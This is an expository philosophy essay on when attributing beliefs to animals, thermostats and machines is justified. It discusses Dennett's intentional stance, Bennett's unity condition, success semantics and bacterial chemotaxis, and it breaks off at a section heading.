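# Morgan's canon and explanatory indispensability: when attributing beliefs to animals and neural networks is justified

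## What it means to explain behaviour by belief, and why a minimum standard was proposed

People explain much of what other people do by what those people believe and want, and they often explain dogs, chess programs and even thermostats the same way. Philosophers of mind and comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have argued for more than a century about how simple a creature or system can be before such explanations are no longer justified. The best-known limit is Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's rule of 1894 against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. Philosophers later proposed other limits, partly because some of their theories of belief implied that far more things have beliefs than anyone had wanted to accept. Trained neural networks raise the same problem in a new form, since engineers can read every number inside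 such a network and still find it natural to talk about what it "thinks".

### One action, two explanations

Suppose Maria walks to the kitchen and opens a cupboard. Her brother explains that she wants a biscuit and believes there are biscuits in the cupboard. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, and a desire is a state that aims at making it a certain way. What a person believes or wants is the content of that state. The content of Maria's belief is that there are biscuits in the cupboard, so her belief is false if the cupboard is empty.

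The brother has given an intentional explanation, which accounts for what a system does by what it believes and wants. (Philosophers call states "intentional" when they are about something, whether or not anybody does anything on purpose.) A physiologist could explain the same trip by following signals from Maria's motor cortex down the spinal cord to the muscles of her legs and arm. This would be a mechanistic description, which accounts for behaviour by internal parts and causal steps, or by fixed rules from input to output, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Both accounts can be true, but they are useful for different things. The brother knows that Maria would have gone to the shop if she had thought the cupboard was empty, but he doesn't know which hand she will use to open the door.

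Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in pairs, and an observer can invent any number of pairs to fit a single act. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, gives the example of an animal that climbs a tree. It might have wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or wanted food and thought the treetop was edible. Because so many pairs fit equally well, none of them explains the act. Bennett proposes looking at many episodes and at what the animal senses in each. The beliefs the observer ascribes must vary regularly with the animal's surroundings, and the desires must stay fairly steady or change for visible reasons, as hunger does after a meal.

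### Success semantics

A theory of belief also has to specify what a given belief is about. One candidate is success semantics, which holds that a belief's truth condition (how the world must be for the belief to be true) is whatever guarantees the success of the actions that the belief and a desire together cause. The idea goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so one might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested this only for simple beliefs like the chicken's, and then left them aside because he preferred to discuss the beliefs that people put into words.

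J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction in 1990, as Nanay recounts in *Success semantics* (2012), so his formula applies to any belief. A belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the action it would cause, when combined with a desire, fulfils that desire. For example, Maria's belief, combined with her desire for a biscuit, causes her to go to the cupboard. Going there gets her a biscuit if there are biscuits in it, so she believes that there are biscuits in the cupboard.

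Critics soon objected to the word "guarantee". Maria will fail if she is right about the biscuits but wrong about where the kitchen is. The usual reply is that the same belief contributes to many actions, combined with different beliefs each time, so a theorist can work out all the contents together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. A locked cupboard is a harder case, because Maria may have no false beliefs and still not get the biscuits. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay objects that people often act without any such belief; they merely lack the belief that something will stop them. And if Whyte defines the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, then the guarantee is true by definition and the theory is empty. Nanay proposes going back to Ramsey and keeping the theory for the simple states that directly guide action,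 but these are the states for which the theory's conditions are easiest to meet.

### The thermostat

The standard example is a thermostat, which the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. McCarthy credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

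Whyte's formula gives much the same result. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip curls in the cold until it touches a contact, which closes the switch and turns on the furnace. If we grant the thermostat the goal of bringing the room towards the right temperature, the curled strip and the goal together cause this action. Leaving aside broken furnaces and open windows, the action is guaranteed to serve the goal if the room is too cold. That is therefore the truth condition of the strip's state, and the thermostat appears to believe that the room is too cold. This belief can also be false. If someone holds an ice cube against the device on a warm day, the strip curls, the furnace comes on and the room overheats.

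The questionable step is granting the thermostat a goal. Whyte later tied basic desires to learning. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever outcome makes the desire subside and strengthens the behaviour that led to that outcome. An ordinary thermostat learns nothing, so on Whyte's full theory it may well have no desires, and therefore no beliefs. But many philosophers take a looser view, on which behaviour has a goal if natural selection shaped it to bring about some result. De Souza Filho argues in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* that, on this view, the same reasoning applies to bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down into water free of the oxygen that would kill them, and to the hormone that makes the kidneys dilute over-concentrated blood. Both cases would then involve representations, states that stand for something in the world, even if nobody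 wanted to call them full beliefs. De Souza Filho considers this plainly too liberal.

### Three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) used the term "stances" for different ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting the effect of leaving a pot on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance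 treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. For example, they might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it can see that doing so would lose a rook. Neither the physical nor the design stance involves beliefs or desires, so both belong with mechanistic description.

Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including some about whether the boiler is on. McCarthy attributed no beliefs about the boiler to it, and the disagreement suggests how little evidence there is for deciding what a thermostat believes. Dennett noted that the same device would regulate the water level if connected to a water tank, or the speed if connected to a train, so little about the device itself makes its states concern temperature.

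A lectern is an even weaker candidate for belief than a thermostat. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict from this that it won't move. Dennett objected that everyone already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs to it added no predictive power.

### The indispensability test

The indispensability test turns that complaint into a general minimum standard. It allows us to ascribe belief only where intentional explanation predicts or unifies behaviour better than mechanistic description does. De Souza Filho defends a similar test for representations, under which a scientist may posit one only if it explains something that an account without it cannot. The philosopher Tyler Burge had already argued that once a biologist has described what the magnets in the bacteria are for, the bacteria's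 normal environment and their sensitivity to magnetic forces, calling the state a representation explains nothing further.

Philosophers can mean several things by a "better" explanation, and a system may do well by one standard and badly by another. One standard is whether ascribing beliefs lets someone predict more behaviour, or predict it from less information. Another is unification. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition requires intentional concepts to group together episodes that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. The most demanding standard is that belief should supply a causal explanation that nothing else can. Bennett traces this demand to Descartes, who refused to credit animals with thoughts because he took bodily causes to be enough for everything they do. Antoine Arnauld warned him that people would find it hard to believe that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's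 eye could set the sheep running with no soul involved. Bennett worries that if belief had to fill a gap in the physical causes, a complete physiology of human movement would show that nobody believes anything.

The simple thermostat does badly on all of these. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, describes all its behaviour with one rule: the switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule covers every case and predicts whatever the beliefs would predict, and the wiring accounts for every causal step. McCarthy found that ascribing beliefs brings a small gain in unity, because the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms, but a rule about closing at one temperature and opening at another also applies to all of them.

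McCarthy's other examples are less one-sided. Suppose a shared computer won't run someone's program. A technician may wonder whether the system believes that the user's quota has run out, or that the program has only just run, and can often check these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the system's inner workings. This helps with prediction and repair, but it doesn't meet the causal demand, because the computer's circuits still account for every step.

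### What the test is a test of

The test is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for the disputes that follow. On the constitutive reading, it states what having a belief consists in. Dennett held a view of this kind, on which all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. Philosophers call the general idea interpretivism, and Curry sums it up as the claim that to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing. Byrne's *Interpretivism* sets out the boldest form, on which an idealised human interpreter could discover exactly what someone believes, because the best judgements about a person's beliefs cannot differ from the truth about them. Mölder, in *Belief*, is among those who still defend a constitutive role for interpretation.

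On the evidential reading, the test covers only when someone is justified in ascribing a belief, so a creature might have beliefs that nobody has grounds to ascribe. The two readings are easy to confuse. De Souza Filho, for example, starts with what scientists are justified in positing and ends with a boundary between states that represent and states that do not.

The evidential and constitutive readings can give different verdicts on the same case. When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, a naturalist who knows nothing of its nervous system supposes that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. Suppose, as Bennett does, that one fairly simple mechanism ties the tongue's movement to the fly's position. On the evidential reading, the naturalist was justified because this was the best explanation the evidence allowed. On the constitutive reading, the ascription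 was false from the start if the comparison is with the mechanism that is actually there. Bennett expects people who learn of the mechanism to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he agrees with them. The philosopher Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs because somebody discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that the verdict depends on whether there is a single mechanism, known or not.

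### Indispensable for whom?

Davidson's worry arises because "indispensable" is usually short for "indispensable to somebody". A householder who doesn't know how a thermostat works may find it useful to think of it as wanting the room warmer, while a heating engineer has no use for the idea. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, lists such ignorance among the possible excuses for intentional explanation, because people often do not know the chemistry. But if need alone decided whether something has beliefs, the same thermostat would have them for the householder and not for the engineer. Dennett found that intolerable, and wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

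The relevant observer may be one who knows everything about the mechanism. McCarthy imagined having the complete listing of a program, from which anybody could in principle simulate its behaviour without referring to beliefs. He still saw three reasons to ascribe them. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and ascribing beliefs may yield general statements that no finite number of simulations would. He attributed all three to limits on what people can know and calculate. That seems right for the slow simulation but less obviously right for the general statements, since a faster computer would only produce more simulations, though perhaps someone could prove the same statements from the listing.

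Bennett imagines a superhuman physiologist observing an animal that faces a predator. If the physiologist knows the animal's brain states perfectly, the physiologist can predict every limb movement as it climbs a particular tree. If the knowledge is only very good, the physiologist can predict roughly climbing-like movements somewhere near the tree, but not whether the animal will get a grip, and so not whether it will do anything likely to save itself. Somebody who knows only that the animal has noticed the predator and wants to escape can predict that it will do something likely to save itself, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. This advantage in prediction disappears if the physiologist's knowledge is perfect. Anyone who still wants to ascribe beliefs then has to argue that climbing, swimming and lying still have something in common which the physiologist's account, however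 exact, leaves out.

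## The view that belief must unify behaviour that mechanism leaves unconnected

Climbing, swimming and lying still are alike for an animal facing a predator, in that each might save its life. Bennett based a theory of belief on similarities of this kind in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), and summarised the theory for people who study animals in *Cognitive ethology* (1983). The theory starts with goals. Roughly, an animal has eating as a goal if it kills when killing would lead to eating, climbs when climbing would lead to eating, and so on for anything else it is physically able to do.

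No real animal is that good. Bennett pointed out that he could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and it would go hungry unless he somehow informed it of the arrangement. So the theory covers only what the animal has information about. If it has the information that climbing will lead to food, it climbs. Bennett called having such information "registration" and treated belief as an advanced form of it. He later said he had probably not got the difference between the two quite right, but that this mattered much less than the general structure.

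### Why not always prefer the chemistry?

All of these movements presumably have chemical explanations too, and the principles of chemistry apply more widely and allow more precision than talk of thoughts and wants. In his 1993 comments on Dennett, Bennett considers four possible reasons not to always prefer the chemical explanations.

One justification for attributing beliefs is Descartes' idea that thoughts explain movements which physical causes cannot, but Bennett says nobody believes this today. Another is that we don't know the physical causes, which makes belief a mere stopgap. A more relaxed answer is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at an animal however we like. Bennett thought much of Dennett's writing sounded like this, and that this was how thermostats had come to be credited with beliefs.

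Bennett accepts the answer that intentional explanation groups together episodes that chemistry leaves unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways and on many kinds of evidence, and Bennett finds it incredible that all these episodes share some physiological feature which the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks. Grouping them by their goal also lets us make predictions like "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett concedes that the chemical explanation of any single episode is deeper and, other things being equal, preferable, so his case for attributing beliefs depends entirely on what the episodes have in common.

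This reasoning underlies the unity condition, which Bennett states precisely in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. A system has genuine beliefs and desires only if a single intentional account covers some class of its inputs and outputs, on which the system acted each time because it thought that this was the way to get one particular kind of thing. The same class must not also fall under a single mechanistic generalisation. If it does, the mechanistic explanation takes precedence, because its concepts are more basic and apply more widely. In 1983 Bennett thought that a mechanistic explanation might take precedence even if it needed two or three generalisations to cover what one goal explains.

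### Two ways of getting food

Bennett's example of an animal that does not meet this requirement is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This may get it plenty of food, but we can describe its behaviour without mentioning food. The inputs all belong to one sensory kind (they resemble each other as stimuli), and the outputs all belong to one motor kind (they resemble each other as movements).

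An animal might run, swim, climb or dig for its food, guided sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound or something it sees. In Bennett's first description of such behaviour, the only thing the animal's environments have in common is that it can do something in each of them that will bring it food, and the only thing its movements have in common is that they result in its getting food.

This would be right only for an animal that never made mistakes. A squirrel may dig for a nut that a jay has already taken, and Bennett thinks a theory of belief has to allow for error from the start. So for each episode he introduces a "comparison set" of environments that resemble the actual one in relevant ways, given what the animal can perceive, and in which it can do something to get food. For the squirrel, these would include gardens that look and smell like this one and still have the nut. In the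 amended version, each environment in which the animal acts is significantly similar to ones where it can get food, and each time it moves in a way that would probably get it food if the environment belonged to the comparison set. Usually the environment does belong to the set, and the animal gets food.

Both versions contain the idea of getting food, and Bennett argues that nothing simpler can replace it. This entitles an observer to say that the animal thinks its movements will get it food. The observer would lose that entitlement if the animal turned out to detect the same faint smell on every occasion.

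An experimenter can look for such a hidden stimulus by changing the circumstances. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it detects a certain smell, and this usually takes it away from leopards. Bennett would give it evidence of leopards without the smell, put it where the usual movement won't help, and allow it several trials to learn. If it still tends to get away from the leopards, its behaviour fits the rule about leopards rather than the one about the smell.

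Only the inputs need to be varied, as Bennett came to accept after a criticism by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. An animal might give the same warning call every time, but in response to so many different signs of a predator that the predator is all they have in common. In the reverse case, the same smell would lead an animal to run on one day and dig on another, successfully each time. That would be inexplicable, since nothing would be guiding the choice.

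### Which belief to ascribe

The condition also helps settle what an animal believes. Suppose an animal snaps at flies, and occasionally at fly-sized bits of bark that blow past. It might believe each time that it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it might believe only that it is getting something small and dark, and always be right. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is probably after flies and was mistaken about the bark.

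Bennett's main example is a monkey that gives an alarm call when a leopard is nearby. The monkey may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb trees. If they climb trees whenever it calls, wanting them to climb is enough to explain the calls. If it sometimes calls when the others are already in the trees, it may simply want them to be in trees, whether by climbing or by staying put. To justify the explanation that mentions belief, the observer needs a range of cases in which the right response to a leopard varies and the monkey calls in all of them. The only thing the calls would then have in common is that each was likely to make the others behave appropriately to the information that a leopard was nearby. Bennett thinks that, without language, this is as close as anyone can get to evidence that one animal wants another to believe something.

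*How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett 1991) explains why even this standard is too easy to meet. All the appropriate responses to a predator have the same result, which is that the animals survive. The caller may have learned only that its companions survive if it calls when a predator is near, and that involves no thought about their thoughts. Bennett therefore imagined an object called a Quark, which the animals could eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. News of a Quark would have many uses with no single result in common. If an animal called whenever any of these uses was open to its companions, it would be fair to say that it wanted them to think a Quark was nearby. Bennett could find no other justification for saying this. He suspected that no actual animal would meet the standard, although he found some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

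### Grouping and explaining

A true generalisation can group things together and still explain nothing. Bennett imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. One rule covers all of Joe's hatreds, but it doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards. Similarly, if an animal had many separate food-getting mechanisms by chance, seeing it run and climb for food would be no reason to expect it to dig.

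Bennett therefore added the requirement that the collection not be a coincidence. Natural selection can meet this requirement, since the animal's ancestors passed on these mechanisms because the mechanisms got them food. Learning can also meet it, since an animal that wants food and can find out what works will probably pick up methods we haven't yet seen it use. Either is enough on its own. Bennett describes imaginary "frozen" animals that have an enormous stock of inherited reactions, each suited to its occasion, and can't change any of them. He doubts that such animals exist, but he is willing to explain their behaviour by what they think and want.

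### A bacterium that swims towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes a good test because its behaviour looks purposeful and biologists understand the mechanism in detail. The cell swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles to face a roughly random direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell finds food by chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, even though it cannot steer. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it, and on average it drifts towards the food.

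Receptors in the cell's membrane control how often it tumbles. They are attached to an enzyme, CheA, which passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY. The phosphorylated CheY travels to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, less phosphorylated CheY reaches the motors, and the run continues.

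One enzyme keeps adding methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, and another removes them when CheA is too active. This brings tumbling back to its normal rate even though the attractant is still there. Without this adjustment, a cell in a uniformly rich broth would hardly ever tumble, and it could not tell a better place from a good one. Methylation lags behind binding, so the number of methyl groups reflects how much attractant surrounded the cell a little earlier, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between the present concentration and the recent one.

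The bacterium tumbles less when CheA is less active than usual and more when CheA is more active than usual. This single rule covers the behaviour that we might otherwise explain by saying that the bacterium wants food, remembers how things were a moment ago and thinks that they are getting better. The bacterium is much like the creature with the tentacles, with a short memory added. "Food" isn't even a very good description of what it swims towards, since it cannot use some of the chemicals that attract it as food.

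The bacterium's case is slightly better than the tentacle animal's, because *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor that together respond to amino acids, sugars, oxygen and several other things. If we counted each of these as a separate sensory kind, we would need several rules. But the list is short, and the response varies only in how soon the cell tumbles. The bacterium either fails the unity condition or passes so weakly that ascribing beliefs to it gains almost nothing.

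### Improving the thermostat

A thermostat fails for the same reason, but an engineer could add to it. Suppose one sensor detects frost outside and turns on the furnace, another detects sunlight and lowers the blinds, a third detects a crowd in the room and opens a vent, and a dozen more do similar jobs, each with its own wiring. No single rule about stimuli and movements covers all this behaviour, but "it does what will keep the room comfortable" does. The engineer therefore seems to have given the thermostat beliefs just by adding separate devices. Bennett's requirement about coincidence doesn't rule this out, because he accepts a designer's purpose as a substitute for natural selection, and the engineer chose every part to keep the room comfortable.

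Bennett replies that justification comes in degrees. Ascribing beliefs is wrong if the intentional pattern coincides with a single mechanistic pattern, and fully justified if it covers thousands of different mechanisms. He calls many cases in between "so-so: permissible but not very good". The improved thermostat is one of these, near the bottom of the range. No particular sensor gives it a belief, just as no particular hair makes a man bearded. Bennett also says that the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts, so he would have to accept that a machine with sufficiently varied mechanisms meets it.

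That would not yet make the machine a believer, because Bennett says only that the condition is necessary for belief, and he mentions other possible requirements. One is that the inner routes serving the same goal tend to share physical parts, a requirement the separately wired thermostat would fail. Another is that what a system senses now can change how it responds to something later, without immediately affecting its behaviour.

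On the evidential reading of the test, the reply about degrees answers the objection about sensors reasonably well, since justification can clearly be better or worse. The reply works less well on the constitutive reading, because it is hard to see how a thermostat could have a state that is only to some degree a belief.

### What counts as one generalisation

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied with a different difficulty, that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another may call "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", a tropism being an automatic response to a stimulus. If an animal calls in response to a certain smell, rustle and shape in the grass, "it thinks there is a predator nearby" may just be a short way of writing that list. The list can also be made to look like a single generalisation, that the animal calls whenever it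 meets the smell, the rustle or the shape. If such rules count as connecting behaviour, every creature has one, which leaves nothing for belief to unify, and so on this view no creature has beliefs.

Bennett does restrict the vocabulary for defining a sensory kind. The definition must describe what the stimuli themselves are like, as they strike the animal rather than us, without words like "evidence". Stimuli that differ only in the values of a few parameters, such as the position of a fly, still count as one kind. This excludes arbitrary lists, but "a few" still needs a limit, because a formula with enough parameters could cover almost any behaviour.

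Inner states cause more trouble. Suppose a monkey's brain contains a group of cells that fire at any of dozens of signs of a predator. The rule "Whenever these cells fire, the monkey calls" then covers every call and mentions only cells. If it counts as a mechanistic generalisation, the monkey fails the test because its brain brings the evidence together, as we would expect a believer's brain to do. Bennett's definition excludes the rule, since firing cells are neither stimuli nor movements. But it then also excludes the rule about CheA, and the case against the bacterium rests on how few things it can detect. Bennett often writes as if a single mechanism were the same thing as a single rule about stimuli and movements, but the monkey has a single mechanism and no such rule. The reply about degrees doesn't help, because placing a creature on the scale means counting its mechanisms, and the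 count depends on the vocabulary used to describe them.

Bennett's argument from prediction is stronger. A list of past triggers gives no reason to expect another, but an animal that has evolved or learned to avoid predators will probably respond to signs nobody has tested yet. Dennett agreed and said he couldn't see how this differed from his own view.

### Sterelny and Bermúdez on flexible behaviour

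Other philosophers have also required that behaviour not depend on a single stimulus, but they differ over where flexibility is needed. Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), as Christensen describes it in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, sets out increasingly complex grades of representation. The simplest are detection systems, which connect one signal to one response. A cockroach runs from the puff of air that a striking toad makes. Animals with robust tracking use several cues for the same thing, as reed warblers do when they check their nests for the eggs of other birds. Belief-like states, which Sterelny calls decoupled representations, also need response breadth, meaning the same state can lead to different behaviour on different occasions. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more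 alert.

Bennett's animal, which always gives the same warning call, has robust tracking without response breadth, so it could satisfy the unity condition and still fall short of Sterelny's standard. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau 2004) discusses a loophole in that standard. Perhaps the monkey has no general state for "eagle", but one for an eagle far away and another for an eagle about to strike, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such still has no fixed response. Papineau accepts this but prefers another criterion, on which a state is belief-like if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivations. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Having separate states for near and far trees wouldn't remove this flexibility.

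Papineau's criterion also fits the idea that beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires, and it suggests what experimenters could test. A rat that has only learned to press a lever when a bell rings will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned that pressing produces food, it will press only when it wants food, and it might learn to pull a chain at the same bell when thirsty. Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations evolved late, perhaps with the social lives of great apes. Papineau expects to find them in rats, but warns that even an animal that uses a tree for both shade and fruit may be responding to two different visual cues.

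According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, José Luis Bermúdez defended a kind of content that could explain the behaviour of creatures that lack language without crediting them with concepts. He ascribes such content only where no lawlike connection links what the creature senses to what it does. If a stimulus always produces the same movement, the stimulus explains the movement, and positing a representation in between adds nothing. Aguilera, in a doctoral thesis, takes Bermúdez's threshold for mentality to be "proto-inferences", simple steps of reasoning that need no language. For example, an animal that has learned that gazelles avoid a water hole when a lion is there might go down to drink because it can see gazelles.

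Bennett's frozen animals show how much these requirements differ. Each of their thousands of reactions is as rigid as the cockroach's, so Bermúdez would have no reason to say that the animals represent anything. Bennett accepts them as believers because their reactions as a whole form a pattern that no single mechanism covers. He was less sure what to say if we discovered that such an animal's brain dealt with each situation by a different mechanism, and that nothing in it was responsible for the pattern as a whole. He wrote in 1991 that, when asked whether we would still say the animal had the belief, he was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?"

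## The view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour that a complete physics would miss

Bennett's "Why not?" is close to what Dennett had been arguing for years: a creature has beliefs if its behaviour shows the right pattern, whatever mechanism produces it. In *True Believers*, Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that observers can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well their predictions turn out. He placed this position between two others. Some people think that whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like whether they have a virus, a fact about the inside of their body that physiologists could in principle discover even if the person refused to say. Others think it is more like whether someone has style or talent, which depends on the interests of the person asking.

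### How the stance makes predictions

An observer who takes the stance starts by ascribing to a system belief in the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. The observer first ascribes to people desires for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true ones. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because they heard it from a friend whom they rightly think clever and honest. If the system's behaviour is less than perfectly rational, the observer expects less rationality from it next time.

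Such predictions are rarely exact. Nobody can predict every purchase a share trader will make, but an observer may be confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones, so an opponent who expects a sensible move can rule out most of the possibilities.

The stance also works a little on things that few people would call believers. Dennett's examples include clams, which stay shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician worked out how to protect Dennett's water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett declined to sort these cases into real believers and things we merely treat as believers, because he thought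 only a decree could end the sorting. But he still had to show that his definition excluded something, and the lectern was the obvious challenge.

### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett objected that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and that we made up its beliefs and desires to fit. He said people, animals and computers are different because the intentional stance often "gives us predictive power we can get by no other method".

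The trouble with this answer is the word "us". In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. This mattered little at the time, because he also said in that paper that calling a chess computer an intentional system did not imply that it really had beliefs. By 1981, Dennett was saying that any system the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. If being predictable in this way still depended on who was predicting, so would having beliefs.

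The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised the problem with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do by calculating the paths of particles. They see only particles, not brokers, bids or sell orders, yet they know days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, trace the difficulty to the answer about the lectern. If having beliefs means that observers need the stance to predict you, we have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians. And if the Martians' view were the one that counted, we would lose our beliefs when they arrived, even though nothing about us had changed.

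Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict exactly how his fingers would move as he dialled and how his vocal cords would vibrate as he spoke. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with another finger, worded the order differently, or had a colleague place it. Dennett compares this to the spark plug in an engine. Someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could do the plug's job has not understood the engine, however well they know the plug that is in it. He adds that what people do sometimes depends on whether they believe a certain thing, and not on any of the other ways in which they are alike or different.

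The Martians could discover some of this by repeating their calculation with a different finger and finding that the market did the same thing. After a million repetitions they would have a list of a million movements with the same effect on the market, but they would still not have noticed that each was a way of ordering 500 shares. This is the kind of similarity that Bennett found in climbing, swimming and lying still. However, nothing in the story prevents the Martians from noticing it, and Dennett admits that they must already have the concepts. Beings who observe, predict and communicate have to think of themselves as having beliefs, so at most the Martians have failed to apply the idea to us.

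### A prediction contest

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including the car slowing at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. The Martian can't explain how the human succeeded without these calculations.

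A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also calculate the human's prediction in advance, since the human is made of particles too. Dennett replied that this would be like watching words appear on a Ouija board. The Martian would know what the human was going to say, but not how the prediction could be true when the human had so little information about the car.

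McGregor and Chrisley object that the contest doesn't depend on beliefs. Suppose a rock is about to roll down a rough slope with a line painted across it halfway down. The human sees that nothing on the slope will catch the rock, so it will reach the bottom and must cross the line on the way. The Martian, who calculates every bounce, is as puzzled by this successful prediction as by the other one, though nobody has ascribed beliefs to the rock. The puzzle arises because Dennett allows the Martian to reason only forwards, one instant at a time. Once the Martian may also reason from where things end up, it can solve the puzzle without using the idea of a belief.

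This is a good objection to using the contest as evidence for beliefs in particular, since a short prediction can beat a long one wherever details cancel out. But it doesn't show that the Martian could predict the outcome of Mrs Gardner's call as easily as the rock's path. The rock's path doesn't depend on what anyone says, but whether the car arrives with a bottle in it depends on what she says on the telephone, and she could have asked for wine in thousands of different ways. To predict the bottle from her words, the Martian has to group the sentences that would have had the same result, and the obvious way is by what they would lead the caller to believe she wants.

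McGregor and Chrisley also accuse Dennett of circularity, because he explains the stance as treating something as if it had beliefs and desires, and then explains belief as what the stance ascribes. Dennett had said in 1971 that ascriptions of belief and desire are bound to depend on each other, and that a creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well anchor them. These help an observer decide which beliefs to ascribe, but they don't answer McGregor and Chrisley's question of which systems the stance will work on, in terms that avoid belief.

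### Bars and noise

Dennett still had to explain what it means for a pattern to be objectively there. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which would make five black bars, but it also changed some dots at random, more in some pictures than in others. One picture shows almost perfect bars, some show speckled bars, and one looks like pure static.

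Someone sending one of these pictures to a friend can always list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice). Dennett calls this list the bit map. For the clearest picture, they can send a much shorter message, such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88...". The list of exceptions gets longer as the noise increases. For the picture that looks like static, the message is no shorter than the bit map, and Dennett concludes that the bars are not really there, even though he knows how the program made the picture.

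He therefore defines data as containing a real pattern if a message shorter than the bit map would convey them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The quoted clause makes the pattern independent of observers. If someone converted one of the speckled pictures into a string of letters and digits, no human would notice the bars, but a creature with different senses might, and the short description would exist either way. Other philosophers have since developed formal measures of how efficient such descriptions are.

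A description can also be useful without being exact. Often it is enough to know that the picture shows bars with a quarter of the dots changed, without knowing which ones, or simply that it shows bars. Ascribing a belief or desire is usually like this. "She wants wine with dinner" lets us predict that a bottle will reach the house, but it leaves out nearly everything about how, and the prediction is sometimes wrong.

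### A chess player made of dots

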